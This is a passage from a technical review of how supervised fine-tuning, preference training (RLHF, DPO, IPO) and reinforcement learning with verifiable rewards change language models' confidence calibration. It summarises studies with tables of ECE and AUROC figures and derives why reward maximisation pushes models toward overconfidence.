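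The results for average token probability alone are more favorable. Its PRR rose in 13 of the 18 model-task pairs, and four of the five declines were in math. A model without fine-tuning may not attempt the task properly, so the first epoch is a fairer starting point. From there to the end of training, PRR rose in 15 of the 18 pairs, though many changes were small compared with the variation between random seeds.

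The ranking can still change a lot during training. The researchers also trained each model for ten epochs, with three seeds, and recorded the largest drop in PRR from one epoch to the next. For average token probability, this drop ranged from 0.02 to 0.20, depending on the model and task, and for one of the other scores it reached 0.29. Each figure is the worst of nine epoch-to-epoch changes, so a typical change is smaller. The 0.20 drop also had a standard deviation of 0.10 across seeds. Even so, someone who tests a score at one epoch and deploys the model from the next could get a noticeably worse ranking.

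From one epoch to the next, average token probability rose for 51% to 68% of test answers. In question answering and math, most of the answers that gained confidence did not improve. Llama-3.1-8B had the worst result in question answering. Between the first epoch and the end of training, 51% of its answers gained confidence while getting worse, and only 12% lost confidence while improving. In some cases, confidence was also slightly higher for answers that resembled the training data, regardless of their quality.

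### When fine-tuning restores calibration

SFT can also make an overconfident model much better calibrated. In *Know When You're Wrong*, Xie, Liu and Yao (2026) started with Qwen3-4B-Instruct, a chat model whose earlier training had ended with reinforcement learning. They trained three copies on the same questions: one with SFT, one with DPO and one with GRPO (group relative policy optimization), a reinforcement learning method that here rewarded correct answers.

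On four classification tasks, confidence was the probability of the chosen label, relative to the other permitted labels. On three tasks with free-form answers, the researchers asked the model whether its answer was correct and compared the probabilities of "Yes" and "No". The averages over all seven tasks were:

| Model | Accuracy | AUROC | ECE |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 78.2% | 0.806 | 0.163 |
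| After SFT | 82.0% | 0.879 | 0.034 |
| After GRPO | 80.6% | 0.809 | 0.135 |
| After DPO | 81.3% | 0.785 | 0.117 |

Xie and colleagues say that GRPO and DPO made confidence less reliable, but both methods lowered the ECE, which the researchers attribute to higher accuracy. Of the averages in the table, only DPO's AUROC got worse. The original model had already been through reinforcement learning, so the experiment shows that more reinforcement learning didn't fix the overconfidence, but it doesn't show that reinforcement learning caused it.

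The improvement from SFT is clear, however. The researchers sorted the answers to BoolQ, a set of yes-or-no questions about short passages, into ten equal groups by confidence. In the original model, average confidence rounded to 100% in nine of the groups, although accuracy in those groups ranged from 65% to nearly 100%. A 95% confidence threshold would accept about nine tenths of the original model's answers, 12% of which were wrong. After SFT, the same threshold would accept about half, about 1.5% of which were wrong.

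Part of the explanation is that this training involved little repetition. It ran for 1,600 steps of 32 examples each, or about one and a half passes through a dataset of 35,000 examples. The example answers to math and trivia questions were also the model's own correct attempts. These answers were already likely under the model, so training on them was less likely to teach it to assert things it didn't know. Training on the model's own solutions to GSM8K problems raised accuracy from 92.5% to 94.6%, whereas training on the solutions that came with the dataset reduced it to 83.1%.

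The most important difference is probably that SFT trained the confidence score itself. The data included right and wrong attempts at math and trivia questions, together with the correct verdict, "Yes" or "No". If 70% of attempts of some recognizable kind are right, the cross-entropy loss is lowest when the model gives "Yes" a probability of 70%. GRPO used the same items but rewarded only a correct verdict, so the best strategy was to answer "Yes" every time. (The DPO comparison is weaker. For math and trivia, the rejected answer in each pair was an empty string, which says nothing about how to recognize a wrong answer.)

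Ordinary fine-tuning seldom includes feedback on the model's own answers. *Confident in a Confidence Score* trained models on reference translations and solutions, then measured confidence from the text the models wrote. Zhu and colleagues trained their models on other writers' replies, and calibration mostly got worse with each pass. Xie and colleagues also tested their models on the benchmarks that supplied the training data. Their result is good evidence that SFT can calibrate a chosen score on familiar tasks, but it doesn't show that general instruction tuning will do the same.

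### Confidence in an answer presented as the model's own

When a model judges an answer, its confidence can also depend on who seems to have written it. Sanz-Guerrero, Mager and von der Wense (2026), in *Large Language Models Are Overconfident in Their Own Responses*, tested six open chat models on multiple-choice questions from MMLU. They put each of the four options in turn either into the model's own reply or into the user's message, and asked how likely it was to be correct. They measured confidence as the probability of "true", as a stated percentage and on a verbal scale from "very low" to "very high". The average ECE was:

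| Model and source of the answer | Probability of "true" | Percentage | Verbal scale |
|---|---|---|---|
| Base model | 0.096 | 0.393 | 0.340 |
| Chat model, its own reply | 0.288 | 0.608 | 0.501 |
| Chat model, user's message | 0.190 | 0.429 | 0.240 |

Moving the answer to the user's message cut the chat models' ECE by 34%, 29% and 52%. It closed about half of the gap to the base models for the probability of "true" and about four fifths for the percentage. On the verbal scale, the chat models became better calibrated than the base models.

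These shares may overstate the effect of ownership. For the percentage and the verbal scale, the question also changed from "your answer" in one version to "the answer" in the other. The model also hadn't chosen most of the answers that the researchers put into its reply. Three of the four options are always wrong, so anything that lowers confidence in all of them will tend to improve ECE, even if the model gets no better at telling right answers from wrong ones. Much overconfidence remained even with the answers in the user's message. Confidence in the four options should add up to 100%, but the average total ranged from about 135% to 243%, depending on the measure.

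The effect also occurred with open-ended questions and in GPT-5.2, whose ECE on MMLU was 0.08 to 0.11 higher for answers presented as its own. But it varied widely between models. For Qwen3-4B, which belongs to the model family that Xie and colleagues used, presenting the answer as the user's lowered the average probability of "true" by 16 points but barely changed the ECE (0.212 instead of 0.214). Presenting answers as the model's own therefore probably explains little of the overconfidence that SFT removed in their experiment. It also cannot explain overconfidence in the probability of the answer itself, since that measure does not involve the model judging its own reply. On that measure, chat models were much worse calibrated than base models even without the chat format.

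## How does preference training change confidence?

Chat models have usually gone through both supervised fine-tuning (SFT) and preference training, so either stage could be responsible for their overconfidence. The best-known early evidence comes from reliability diagrams in OpenAI's *GPT-4 Technical Report* (2023). On part of MMLU, a set of multiple-choice exam questions, the expected calibration error (ECE) was 0.007 for the pretrained model and 0.074 after post-training, which included reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). The report has no diagram for the stage in between, so the result can't separate the effect of RLHF from that of SFT. Of the three Mistral models that Nakkiran and colleagues compared, only the one trained with direct preference optimization (DPO) was clearly miscalibrated, which suggests that preference training is responsible. There is also a theoretical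 reason to expect preference training to harm calibration.

### How a reward changes the probabilities

RLHF starts from pairs of answers that people have compared. A reward model learns to give each answer y a score r(y), so that the answer people preferred tends to score higher. The usual assumption, called the Bradley–Terry model, is that

Pr(people prefer A to B) = 1/(1 + e^(−(r(A) − r(B))))

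A reward gap of 1 then means that people choose A 73% of the time.

The language model next trains to earn a high reward without moving far from a reference model, usually a copy of itself from the end of SFT. For each question, it maximizes

average reward − β × sum of p(y) × log(p(y)/p_ref(y))

where p is the trained model's probability for an answer and p_ref is the reference model's. The sum is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which is zero if the two models agree and positive otherwise, and β sets the size of the penalty. To find the maximum, define a new distribution

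p\*(y) = p_ref(y) × exp(r(y)/β)/Z

where Z makes the probabilities add up to 1. Solving this for r(y) and substituting it into the objective gives

β log Z − β × sum of p(y) × log(p(y)/p\*(y))

The first term doesn't depend on p, and the second is zero only when p equals p\*. The best model therefore multiplies each answer's reference probability by exp(reward/β) and rescales.

Suppose the reference model gives answer A 60% and answer B 40%, and the rewards of the two answers differ by 1:

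| β | Odds change by a factor of | A, if A has the higher reward | B, if B has the higher reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2.7 | 80.3% | 64.4% |
| 0.5 | 7.4 | 91.7% | 83.1% |
| 0.1 | 22,026 | 99.997% | 99.993% |

At β = 0.1, the model becomes almost certain of whichever answer has the higher reward, although people would choose that answer only 73% of the time. Without any penalty, the model puts all its probability on the highest-reward answer (Raheja and Pochhi, 2026, *From RLHF to Direct Alignment*). Its semantic confidence would then be 100% on every question, however often it was wrong.

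If the reward rises in proportion to the reference model's log-probability, preference training has the same effect as lowering the temperature. This may be why raising the temperature largely restored the calibration of an early RLHF model from Anthropic.

### Preferred answers and right answers

Bayes' rule also updates a belief by multiplying its odds by a factor, which depends on the new evidence. If the reference model is calibrated, the trained model stays calibrated when exp(reward gap/β) matches the strength of the evidence that A is right. Training doesn't ensure this match, because developers choose β to balance reward against drift from the reference model, and the reward reflects length and tone as well as truth. The resulting probability measures how strongly the training favors an answer, which may differ from how likely the answer is to be right.

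Reward models can even favor high confidence when the answer is worse. In *Taming Overconfidence in LLMs*, Leng, Huang and colleagues (2024) took pairs of better and worse answers from RewardBench, a test set for reward models, and added a random confidence score to each answer. They tested one ordinary reward model and one DPO model, whose probabilities imply a reward for every answer. Given two copies of the same answer, one with a score of 7 to 10 and one with a score of 0 to 3, both models consistently preferred the copy with the high score, even if the answer was the worse one in its original pair. When the better answer had the low score and the worse one had the high score, the models chose the worse answer much more often than they did without scores. The experiment tested only numerical scores, so confident wording may have a different effect.

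A bias like this should raise stated confidence during RLHF. Leng and colleagues measured it before and after training with PPO (proximal policy optimization), the usual reinforcement learning algorithm for RLHF. For Llama3-8B answering without step-by-step reasoning, the results were:

| Questions | Accuracy | ECE | Average confidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| GSM8K (math) | 12.2% → 11.0% | 0.861 → 0.884 | 98.3% → 99.4% |
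| SciQ (science) | 87.3% → 91.1% | 0.093 → 0.068 | 96.6% → 97.9% |
| CommonsenseQA | 71.8% → 76.4% | 0.208 → 0.173 | 92.6% → 93.7% |
| TruthfulQA | 41.1% → 46.5% | 0.461 → 0.425 | 87.3% → 89.0% |
| Object counting | 48.3% → 49.1% | 0.505 → 0.508 | 98.8% → 99.9% |
| Professional knowledge | 48.0% → 50.5% | 0.431 → 0.408 | 91.1% → 91.2% |

The last column is the sum of accuracy and ECE, which equals average confidence if the model is overconfident at every confidence level. On that assumption, confidence rose on all six sets of questions, but only by one or two points, because it was already extremely high after SFT. Accuracy rose more than confidence on four of the six, so ECE fell on those four. Leng and colleagues conclude that PPO harms calibration, but this table gives little support for that. Their results for Mistral-7B support it better, since ECE rose on five of the six sets, though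 never by more than 0.017.

They also tried two remedies. The first trains the reward model further on answers with added confidence scores, teaching it to prefer high scores on better answers and low scores on worse ones. The second changes the reward during PPO, raising it for high stated confidence when the answer scores above the recent average and lowering it when the answer scores below. On CommonsenseQA, Llama3-8B's ECE after PPO fell from 0.173 to 0.121 with the first remedy and 0.046 with the second, with no loss of accuracy. But AUROC was 0.58 after ordinary PPO, 0.56 with the first remedy and 0.58 with the second, so stated confidence remained almost useless for telling right answers from wrong ones.

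Preference training can also make a model worse at noticing its mistakes. In *Forward versus Backward* (2026), a model that checked its own answers flagged 67.8% of its errors before DPO and about 45% afterwards. The trained model made fewer errors, and part of the drop may be because those that remained were harder to spot.

### DPO as margin maximization

DPO does without a separate reward model. Solving the formula for p\* for the reward gives r(y) = β × log(p(y)/p_ref(y)) plus a constant that is the same for every answer to a question. In a comparison of two answers the constant cancels, so the language model's own probabilities can stand in for the rewards. For a pair of answers, define the pair margin as

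m = log(p(preferred)/p_ref(preferred)) − log(p(rejected)/p_ref(rejected))

This measures how far training has shifted the odds towards the preferred answer. The DPO loss is then

log(1 + e^(−β × m))

*Reliability-Weighted Direct Preference Optimization* (2026) explains that this loss is the negative log-likelihood of the recorded preferences under the Bradley–Terry model. It is also the logistic loss of the maximum-margin theorem, with β × m as the score. If the model can satisfy every recorded preference, a larger m always lowers the loss a little more.

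The penalty for moving away from the reference model doesn't prevent this. *A General Theoretical Paradigm to Understand Learning from Human Preferences* (Gheshlaghi Azar, Rowland and colleagues, 2024) gives the example of two answers where people always prefer the first. The Bradley–Terry model can represent this only with an infinite reward gap, so the optimal model gives the second answer a probability of zero, however strong the penalty (β) is. Small samples create the same problem even when people disagree. If 80% of people prefer A, three raters will all choose A about half the time, and if each pair has one rater, every preference looks unanimous.

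Gheshlaghi Azar and colleagues suggest that RLHF may have less of this problem in practice because developers regularize the reward model, which makes it underfit the preferences and keeps its rewards finite. DPO lacks this protection because it has no reward model.

Their alternative, identity preference optimization (IPO), replaces the logistic loss with a squared one. For a single recorded preference, in the form given by *Human Alignment of Large Language Models through Online Preference Optimisation* (2024) and with β again for the strength of the penalty, the loss is

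(m − 1/(2β))²

A pair margin above 1/(2β) raises this loss, so training pulls it back. For the reference model that gives A 60% and B 40%, the two losses are lowest when the probability of A is:

| People who prefer A | DPO, β = 0.5 | DPO, β = 0.1 | IPO, β = 0.5 | IPO, β = 0.1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 60% | 77.1% | 98.9% | 64.7% | 80.3% |
| 80% | 96.0% | 99.9999% | 73.2% | 96.8% |
| 100% | 100% | 100% | 80.3% | 99.6% |

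IPO makes the best margin finite, but a small β still allows very high confidence. The target margin can also be too low. *Preference Learning Algorithms Do Not Learn Preference Rankings* (2024) notes that it has to be large enough to overcome the reference model's preference for the rejected answer. If the reference model gives the preferred answer 10% and the rejected one 90%, IPO with β = 0.5 raises the preferred answer to only 23%, so the model still favors the rejected one.

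The pair margin can grow without the model becoming more confident. Guo, Li and Chen (2025) explain in *Proximalized Preference Optimization for Diverse Feedback Types* that the DPO loss depends only on the relative probability of the two answers, and that in practice both often become less likely. Suppose the preferred answer falls from 10% to 5% and the rejected one from 1% to 0.01%. The pair margin grows by 3.9, even though the model is now half as likely to give the preferred answer. The lost probability has gone to other outputs, and the preference data contain no information about them.

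Some evidence suggests that longer preference training keeps pushing the logits in one direction. *Future Policy Approximation for Offline Reinforcement Learning in LLM Reasoning* (Oh, Choi and colleagues, 2025) cites several studies in which logits moved in a roughly straight line away from the reference model during DPO and reinforcement learning. In the paper's own experiments on math problems, extending this line predicted later checkpoints better than assuming no further change. Moving twice as far along the line has the same effect as halving β, which in the example with a reward gap of 1 would take the model from 91.7% to 98.8%.

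### Confident errors in five pairs of models

Huang, Li and colleagues (2026), in *The Alignment Paradox*, give the most detailed evidence on what happens to high-confidence errors. They compared five base models with their developers' tuned versions on 22,267 factual questions from PopQA and TriviaQA. They measured confidence as the geometric mean of the answer's token probabilities and set the threshold for a high-confidence error at 95%. Two annotators checked 500 of these errors from the tuned models and confirmed that 98.6% were factually wrong.

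The last column below, calculated from the paper's counts, gives the share of answers above the 95% threshold that were wrong. Each cell shows the base model first and the tuned model second.

| Model | Accuracy | ECE | High-confidence errors | Error rate above threshold |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral-7B | 52.3% → 41.6% | 0.097 → 0.378 | 97 → 1,366 | 3.9% → 24.8% |
| Qwen3-8B | 45.9% → 37.9% | 0.042 → 0.400 | 50 → 1,768 | 2.6% → 25.6% |
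| LLaMA-3.1-8B | 55.3% → 45.6% | 0.018 → 0.262 | 38 → 596 | 2.6% → 10.7% |
| Mistral-Nemo-12B | 57.7% → 47.6% | 0.017 → 0.264 | 56 → 560 | 3.2% → 10.5% |
| Qwen3-14B | 51.0% → 43.4% | 0.066 → 0.371 | 104 → 2,061 | 3.7% → 23.5% |

The tuned models made 10 to 35 times as many high-confidence errors as the base models. They gave two to four times as many answers above the 95% confidence threshold, and between a tenth and a quarter of those answers were wrong, whereas the base models' error rates were below the 5% that the threshold would suggest.

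The high-confidence errors were also stable, and 68% of them came back when the researchers drew ten new samples at a temperature of 0.7. Semantic entropy, which depends on disagreement among samples, had an AUROC of 0.78 in base models and 0.51 in tuned ones. Five methods that don't change the weights, including a cautious prompt and a vote among samples, removed at most 8.3% of the high-confidence errors when required to keep 97% of the correct answers.

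The tuned models were less accurate as well as more confident, but the lower accuracy explains little of the increase in high-confidence errors, because total errors rose by only 14% to 24%. A more serious problem is that the paper's figures conflict. Its breakdown by dataset shows Mistral-7B becoming more accurate after tuning, from 28.5% to 38.2% on PopQA and from 45.1% to 59.6% on TriviaQA. For Qwen3-8B, high-confidence errors increase 35-fold in the main results but tenfold in the test of prompts described below. Both sets of figures still show an increase. For Mistral-7B, the error rate above the threshold rises from 4% to 25% in one and from 1% to 15% in the other.

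### How much comes from the prompt?

The base models saw an instruction to answer with only a name, followed by two worked examples. The tuned models saw the instruction in their usual chat format, without the examples. The text before an answer can change its token probabilities a great deal, as Kim and Kang found, so Huang and colleagues also gave three tuned models the bare question:

| Model | Base, instruction and examples | Tuned, chat format | Tuned, bare question | Share of the increase that disappears |
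|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral-7B | 63 | 1,630 | 864 | 49% |
| LLaMA-3-8B | 18 | 637 | 108 | 85% |
| Qwen3-8B | 92 | 924 | 378 | 66% |

Huang and colleagues conclude that changes in the weights account for most of the overconfidence. Yet removing the chat format eliminated half or more of the increase in two models and just under half in the third. Without it, the models still made 4 to 14 times as many high-confidence errors as the base models. Huang and colleagues describe this bare prompt as identical to the one for base models, but it lacks the instruction and examples that the base models received. A fair test would give the base and trained models exactly the same text.

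### Which stage does the damage?

The difference between a developer's tuned model and its base model reflects all the training after pretraining. To separate the stages, Huang and colleagues tracked Tülu 3, an open model family built on LLaMA-3.1-8B. Its developers published a checkpoint after each stage, the last of which was reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards (RLVR).

| Stage | Answers above threshold | High-confidence errors | Error rate above threshold | First-token entropy | First-token margin |
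|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Base | 6.8% | 63 | 4.2% | 3.63 | 1.26 |
| SFT | 14.4% | 258 | 8.0% | 2.82 | 1.47 |
| DPO | 24.1% | 621 | 11.6% | 2.15 | 1.78 |
| RLVR | 28.4% | 852 | 13.5% | 1.94 | 2.02 |

The first-token margin is the gap between the two largest logits at the start of the answer, whether or not the answer is right. It grew at every stage, as did the number of high-confidence errors. DPO added the most high-confidence errors, but SFT raised the error rate among answers above the confidence threshold by about as much. Preference training is therefore one cause of overconfidence in this model family, but not the only one. Answers were about three tokens long at every stage, so the comparison between stages is reasonably fair.

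That isn't true of the second family they followed, Zephyr, which is built on Mistral-7B. Its high-confidence errors went from 186 in the base model to 13 after SFT and 655 after DPO. Typical answers also grew from 3 tokens to about 11 and then 35, and full sentences have a lower average token probability because they can be worded in many ways. At a threshold of 80%, the SFT model made more high-confidence errors than the base model (1,473 against 1,341), so the apparent fiftyfold jump from SFT to DPO is weak evidence of DPO's effect. Huang and colleagues rely instead on the first token, where entropy fell from 3.15 to 1.98 and then to 0.70. But a model that opens most of its answers with "The" can give that word a high probability even when its probabilities for the fact that follows are spread across many options.

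The researchers also used a technique called the logit lens, which reads off a provisional prediction after each layer of the network. In high-confidence answers, the gap between the two largest logits stayed below 0.3 through most of the network and grew past 4 in roughly the last 15% of the layers. The pattern was nearly the same for right and wrong answers, so it gives no early warning of an error. Because the researchers selected only answers that ended with high confidence, the pattern can't explain why the tuned models gave more of them.

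### Ten epochs of DPO

To test the effect of longer preference training directly, Huang and colleagues trained Mistral-7B-Instruct with DPO for ten epochs on 3,000 pairs from UltraFeedback, a set of AI-rated answers. They compared this with a version that limits the margin. The bounded loss is

log(1 + e^(−min(β × m, cap)))

Once a pair reaches its cap, it no longer affects the weights. The cap is 3.8 when the reference model is certain of the first token and falls towards 1.4 as the reference model becomes less certain.

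| Epoch | DPO: accuracy | DPO: high-confidence errors | DPO: first-token margin | DPO: ECE | Bounded: high-confidence errors | Bounded: first-token margin | Bounded: ECE |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 47.6% | 1,630 | 3.61 | 0.282 | 1,591 | 3.60 | 0.279 |
| 3 | 46.8% | 1,890 | 3.92 | 0.324 | 1,612 | 3.71 | 0.291 |
| 5 | 45.8% | 2,045 | 4.12 | 0.354 | 1,610 | 3.74 | 0.298 |
| 8 | 43.8% | 2,409 | 4.38 | 0.391 | 1,559 | 3.78 | 0.332 |
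| 10 | 42.9% | 2,137 | 4.51 | 0.410 | 1,480 | 3.77 | 0.363 |

This is the clearest case of continued preference training making a model more overconfident, but the size of the effect is uncertain. Elsewhere the paper gives the model an ECE of 0.357 before any DPO. From that baseline, ten epochs raised the ECE by 0.053 rather than 0.128. High-confidence errors also peaked at epoch 8 and then fell, although the margin kept growing.

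The bounded loss cut high-confidence errors by 35% at epoch 8 and kept accuracy at about 47.6%. After one epoch, the difference was only 2%. If the model is overconfident at every level, its average confidence equals accuracy plus ECE, which rose from about 76% to 84% under both losses. The bounded loss's lower final ECE would then come from higher accuracy rather than lower average confidence. The cap also limits confidence only loosely. With β = 0.1, a cap of 1.4 allows a pair margin of 14, enough to turn a 60/40 choice between two one-word answers into near-certainty.

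A comparison of different values of β fits the theory better. After one epoch, a weaker penalty went with a larger margin and worse calibration:

| β | First-token margin | High-confidence errors | Accuracy | ECE |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before DPO | 3.61 | 1,615 | 47.8% | 0.357 |
| 0.20 | 3.79 | 1,595 | 47.4% | 0.370 |
| 0.10 | 3.90 | 1,630 | 47.2% | 0.377 |
| 0.05 | 4.07 | 1,701 | 46.8% | 0.389 |

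These changes are small next to the overconfidence that the model already had.

### Do the margins really grow without limit?

Huang and colleagues offer a theorem to explain their results. It covers questions about facts the reference model doesn't know, where the model gives both answers in a pair about the same low probability. The DPO loss keeps falling as the pair margin grows, however large the margin already is, so they conclude that training drives the first-token margin to infinity and the entropy to zero.

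The conclusion doesn't follow from the derivative, although the derivative is correct. A gradient that never reaches zero can still become tiny, and in the maximum-margin theorem the logits grow only with the logarithm of training time. The pair margin can also grow while both answers lose probability to other answers, in which case the gap between the two largest logits need not grow. The theorem also concerns pairs in the training data, whereas the high-confidence errors occurred on test questions that had almost no overlap with those pairs. Whether training on one set of answers makes a model more certain of its wrong answers to other questions depends on how the model generalizes, which the loss alone doesn't determine.

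When Huang and colleagues trained Qwen3-8B with DPO, its first-token margin didn't keep growing but stayed near 2.2, and the bounded loss gave 3% more high-confidence errors than the ordinary loss. They attribute this to the model's high initial entropy of 1.65, compared with 0.91 for Mistral-7B-Instruct. But their theorem applies when the reference model is uncertain, so it would suggest that the model with higher entropy is more at risk.

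Large margins on the training pairs don't predict the number of confident errors either. Huang and colleagues repeated the one-epoch DPO run on Mistral-7B-Instruct with 3,000 human-rated pairs from Anthropic's HH-RLHF dataset, which were harder to fit. The largest margin on the training data was 9, compared with 37 for UltraFeedback, and the first-token margin on test questions was also smaller (3.67 against 3.90). Yet the model trained on HH-RLHF made more high-confidence errors than the one trained on UltraFeedback (1,718 against 1,630).

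## What happens when models are rewarded only for correct answers?

In the Tülu 3 family, the error rate among high-confidence answers rose again in the last training stage, reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards (RLVR). RLVR gives a reward of 1 to answers that pass an automatic check and 0 to all others, so a lucky guess gets the same reward as a correct high-confidence answer.

Suppose a model sees many questions of one kind that it can't tell apart. Each has two candidate answers. A is right for 60% of the questions and B for the other 40%. If the model gives A with probability p, then

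expected cross-entropy loss = −0.6 × ln p − 0.4 × ln(1 − p)

expected reward = 0.6p + 0.4(1 − p) = 0.4 + 0.2p

| Probability of A | Expected loss | Expected reward |
|---|---|---|
| 60% | 0.67 | 0.52 |
| 80% | 0.78 | 0.56 |
| 95% | 1.23 | 0.59 |
| 99% | 1.85 | 0.598 |
| 100% | infinite | 0.60 |

The loss is lowest when the model gives A a probability of 60%, which is calibrated, but the reward is highest when it always answers A. Its semantic confidence is then 100% and its accuracy is 60%, an expected calibration error (ECE) of 0.40. Always answering A is sensible for someone who wants a single answer, since the 60/40 model gives the less likely answer 40% of the time. But the probabilities no longer show how often A is wrong.

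### How the updates get there

GRPO, the usual algorithm for RLVR, samples a group of answers to each question and subtracts the group's average reward from each answer's reward. The result, normally divided by the standard deviation of the group's rewards, is the answer's advantage. The update makes answers with a positive advantage more likely and those with a negative advantage less likely.

Say that six of ten samples are A and four are B. If A is right, the average reward is 0.6, so each A has an advantage of +0.4 and each B of −0.6. If B is right, the average is 0.4 and the advantages are −0.4 and +0.6. The two cases push the logits equally hard in opposite directions, but A is right more often. Without the division, the gap between the logits of A and B therefore grows on average at a rate of

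0.2 × p × (1 − p)

This is positive at every finite gap. In continuous time, a model that starts at 60% reaches 95% at t = 116, 99% at t = 533 and 99.9% at about t = 5,060. The logits grow with the logarithm of training time, as in the maximum-margin theorem. They grow without limit even though the model is wrong on 40% of the questions, whereas under cross-entropy a single training example that the model gets wrong is enough to stop the growth. Training on new questions doesn't prevent this, because always answering A earns the most reward on those too.

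In practice, the growth in confidence slows down. At 99% confidence, 92% of groups of eight samples contain only one answer, so every sample in those groups gets the same reward and the model has no differences to learn from.

Probability can also concentrate among answers that are all correct. Ma, Wen and colleagues (2026), in *Decoupling Reasoning and Confidence*, state that a correctness reward is highest only when one correct response has all the probability. Their own proof shows something weaker, that any mixture of correct responses earns the same. The concentration comes from the updates instead. If each option has its own logit, that logit changes at a rate of

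option's probability × (option's reward − average reward)

Suppose a model produces one correct solution with probability 50%, another with probability 20%, and wrong ones with probability 30%, so the average reward is 0.7. The logits of the two correct solutions then rise at rates of 0.15 and 0.06, so the more common one becomes even more likely relative to the other, although both earn the same reward.

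### What a loss of entropy measures

Developers usually track this concentration by measuring the entropy of the model's next-token predictions. *Understanding and Preventing Entropy Collapse in RLVR with On-Policy Entropy Flow Optimization* (2026) defines the usual measure as token entropy averaged over each response and then over all responses. *What Broke & Why* describes a run in which entropy fell from 0.188 to 0.070 in 250 steps as a search agent stopped exploring.

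Cui and colleagues fitted a formula to this trade in 2025, which *No Free Lunch* (2025) gives as

performance = −a × e^H + b

where H is the entropy and a and b are constants. Performance then has a ceiling of b − a, which the model reaches when its entropy is zero. If the formula held for the search agent, the fall to 0.070 would have used up about 65% of the improvement available.

This trade is avoidable, though. Jin, Gao and colleagues (2025), in *Revisiting Entropy in Reinforcement Learning for Large Reasoning Models*, trained Qwen2.5-Math-7B with GRPO and added a bonus for entropy whenever it fell below its starting level. Accuracy on AIME 2024, a set of competition math problems, kept rising and ended higher than without the bonus. GRPO also limits how much one update can change a token's probability, and raising the upper limit from 20% to 28% made entropy rise instead of fall. Less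 varied training data generally made entropy fall further.

*Not All Entropy Is Equal* (2026) points out that average entropy mixes right responses with wrong ones, and reasoning with formatting. A fall in this average may mean that the model has stopped making certain errors or that it has lost alternative correct solutions. In pretraining, researchers can check calibration by comparing entropy with the loss on the same text. RLVR has no such loss, so falling entropy is a sign of overconfidence only if accuracy doesn't rise to match.

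Jin and colleagues compared the average token probabilities of right and wrong responses. Before training, right responses had clearly higher probabilities. GRPO raised both averages and narrowed the difference. An entropy bonus weakened this effect, and an entropy penalty strengthened it. A smaller difference between averages doesn't prove that token probabilities became worse at ranking right responses above wrong ones, because the spread within each group may also have shrunk.

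An entropy bonus limits confidence without tying it to accuracy. In the 60/40 example, adding α × entropy to the reward means the model maximizes reward by giving A odds of e^(0.2/α), which are correct only when α = 0.49. If A were right for 90% of the questions, α would have to be 0.36, so no single value calibrates the model on both kinds of question. A penalty for moving away from the reference model has a similar weakness.

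### Calibration before and after RLVR

In *Beyond Binary Rewards*, Damani, Puri and colleagues (2025) trained the base model Qwen2.5-7B with RLVR on 20,000 HotpotQA questions, which require combining facts from several paragraphs. They had removed some of the necessary paragraphs from two thirds of the questions, so many could not be answered with certainty. They then measured stated confidence on HotpotQA and six other question sets. The last column again estimates average confidence as accuracy plus ECE.

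| Questions | Model | Accuracy | ECE | Average confidence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| HotpotQA | Base | 39.7% | 0.53 | 93% |
| HotpotQA | After RLVR | 63.0% | 0.37 | 100% |
| Six other sets | Base | 53.3% | 0.40 | 93% |
| Six other sets | After RLVR | 53.9% | 0.46 | 100% |

After reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards (RLVR), the model stated close to 100% confidence in every answer. Its AUROC, which measures how well confidence separates correct answers from wrong ones, was 0.50, no better than chance. Confidence rose by the same amount on HotpotQA, the training task, as on other tasks. Expected calibration error (ECE) fell on HotpotQA because accuracy rose even more than confidence, and it rose on the other tasks because accuracy hardly changed. Damani and colleagues conclude that ordinary reinforcement learning hurts calibration, but their results show this only outside the training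 task.

*On the Pitfalls of Verbalized Confidence Priors for Calibrating Large Reasoning Models* (Wang, Luo and colleagues, 2026) reports the same split in Qwen3-8B, a chat model, after RLVR on math problems. The ECE of the model's stated confidence fell from 0.344 to 0.315 on math and rose from 0.469 to 0.515 on general questions.

Ma and colleagues also trained Qwen3-8B with GRPO on math. These are averages of their results on five sets of math problems:

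| Source of confidence | Model | Accuracy | ECE | AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Token probability | Before | 49.0% | 0.311 | 0.776 |
| Token probability | After GRPO | 60.4% | 0.263 | 0.749 |
| Stated | Before | 46.4% | 0.435 | 0.609 |
| Stated | After GRPO | 57.4% | 0.372 | 0.532 |

Expected calibration error (ECE) improved because accuracy rose faster than confidence, but the ranking of right answers above wrong ones got worse. Ma and colleagues nevertheless describe a severe loss of calibration, based on positive calibration error, which counts only the bins where confidence exceeds accuracy. For token probability, this error rose from 0.312 to 0.362. The paper reports a positive calibration error larger than the ECE, but a sum over some of the bins can't exceed a sum over all of them, so the paper must have calculated it differently from its definition.

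The paper also reports that average confidence on AIME 2024 rose from about 88% to above 98%, which is hard to reconcile with its other figures. With an accuracy of 42.5%, the ECE would have to be at least 0.55, but the reported value is 0.37. The evidence that confidence rises under RLVR is good, since three groups found it in different models. How much this harms calibration is less certain and depends on whether accuracy rises too.

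### Paying for calibrated confidence

Damani and colleagues changed the reward so that it also depends on a confidence q that the model states after its answer. Their method, reinforcement learning with calibration rewards (RLCR), uses

reward = c − (q − c)²

where c is 1 for a correct answer and 0 for a wrong one. If the answer has a chance p of being right, the expected reward is

p − p(1 − q)² − (1 − p)q² = 2pq − q² = p² − (q − p)²

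The last term is zero when q = p and negative otherwise, so the model does best by stating its true chance of being right. It then earns p², which is larger for answers that are more likely to be right, so it also does best by giving its most likely answer. In the 60/40 example:

| Answer | Stated confidence | Expected reward |
|---|---|---|
| A | 60% | 0.36 |
| A | 100% | 0.20 |
| B | 40% | 0.16 |
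| A deliberately wrong answer | 0% | 0 |

Both parts of the reward are necessary. With only the squared error, answering A at 60% would earn −0.24 on average, while a deliberately wrong answer at 0% would earn 0. *CALIBER* (Finlay, Kurien and colleagues, 2026) keeps a correctness reward in its method for this reason.

The choice of squared error also matters. With the logarithmic loss, which is also proper, answer A at 60% confidence would earn an average of 0.6 − 0.67 = −0.07, again less than a deliberately wrong answer. A larger reward for correctness would fix this example but still fail on sufficiently hard questions, because the logarithmic loss has no upper limit. Damani and colleagues prove that any bounded proper loss works if the correctness reward is large enough.

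On HotpotQA, RLCR was nearly as accurate as RLVR (62.1% against 63.0%), and on the other six sets slightly more accurate (56.2% against 53.9%). Its confidence was much better:

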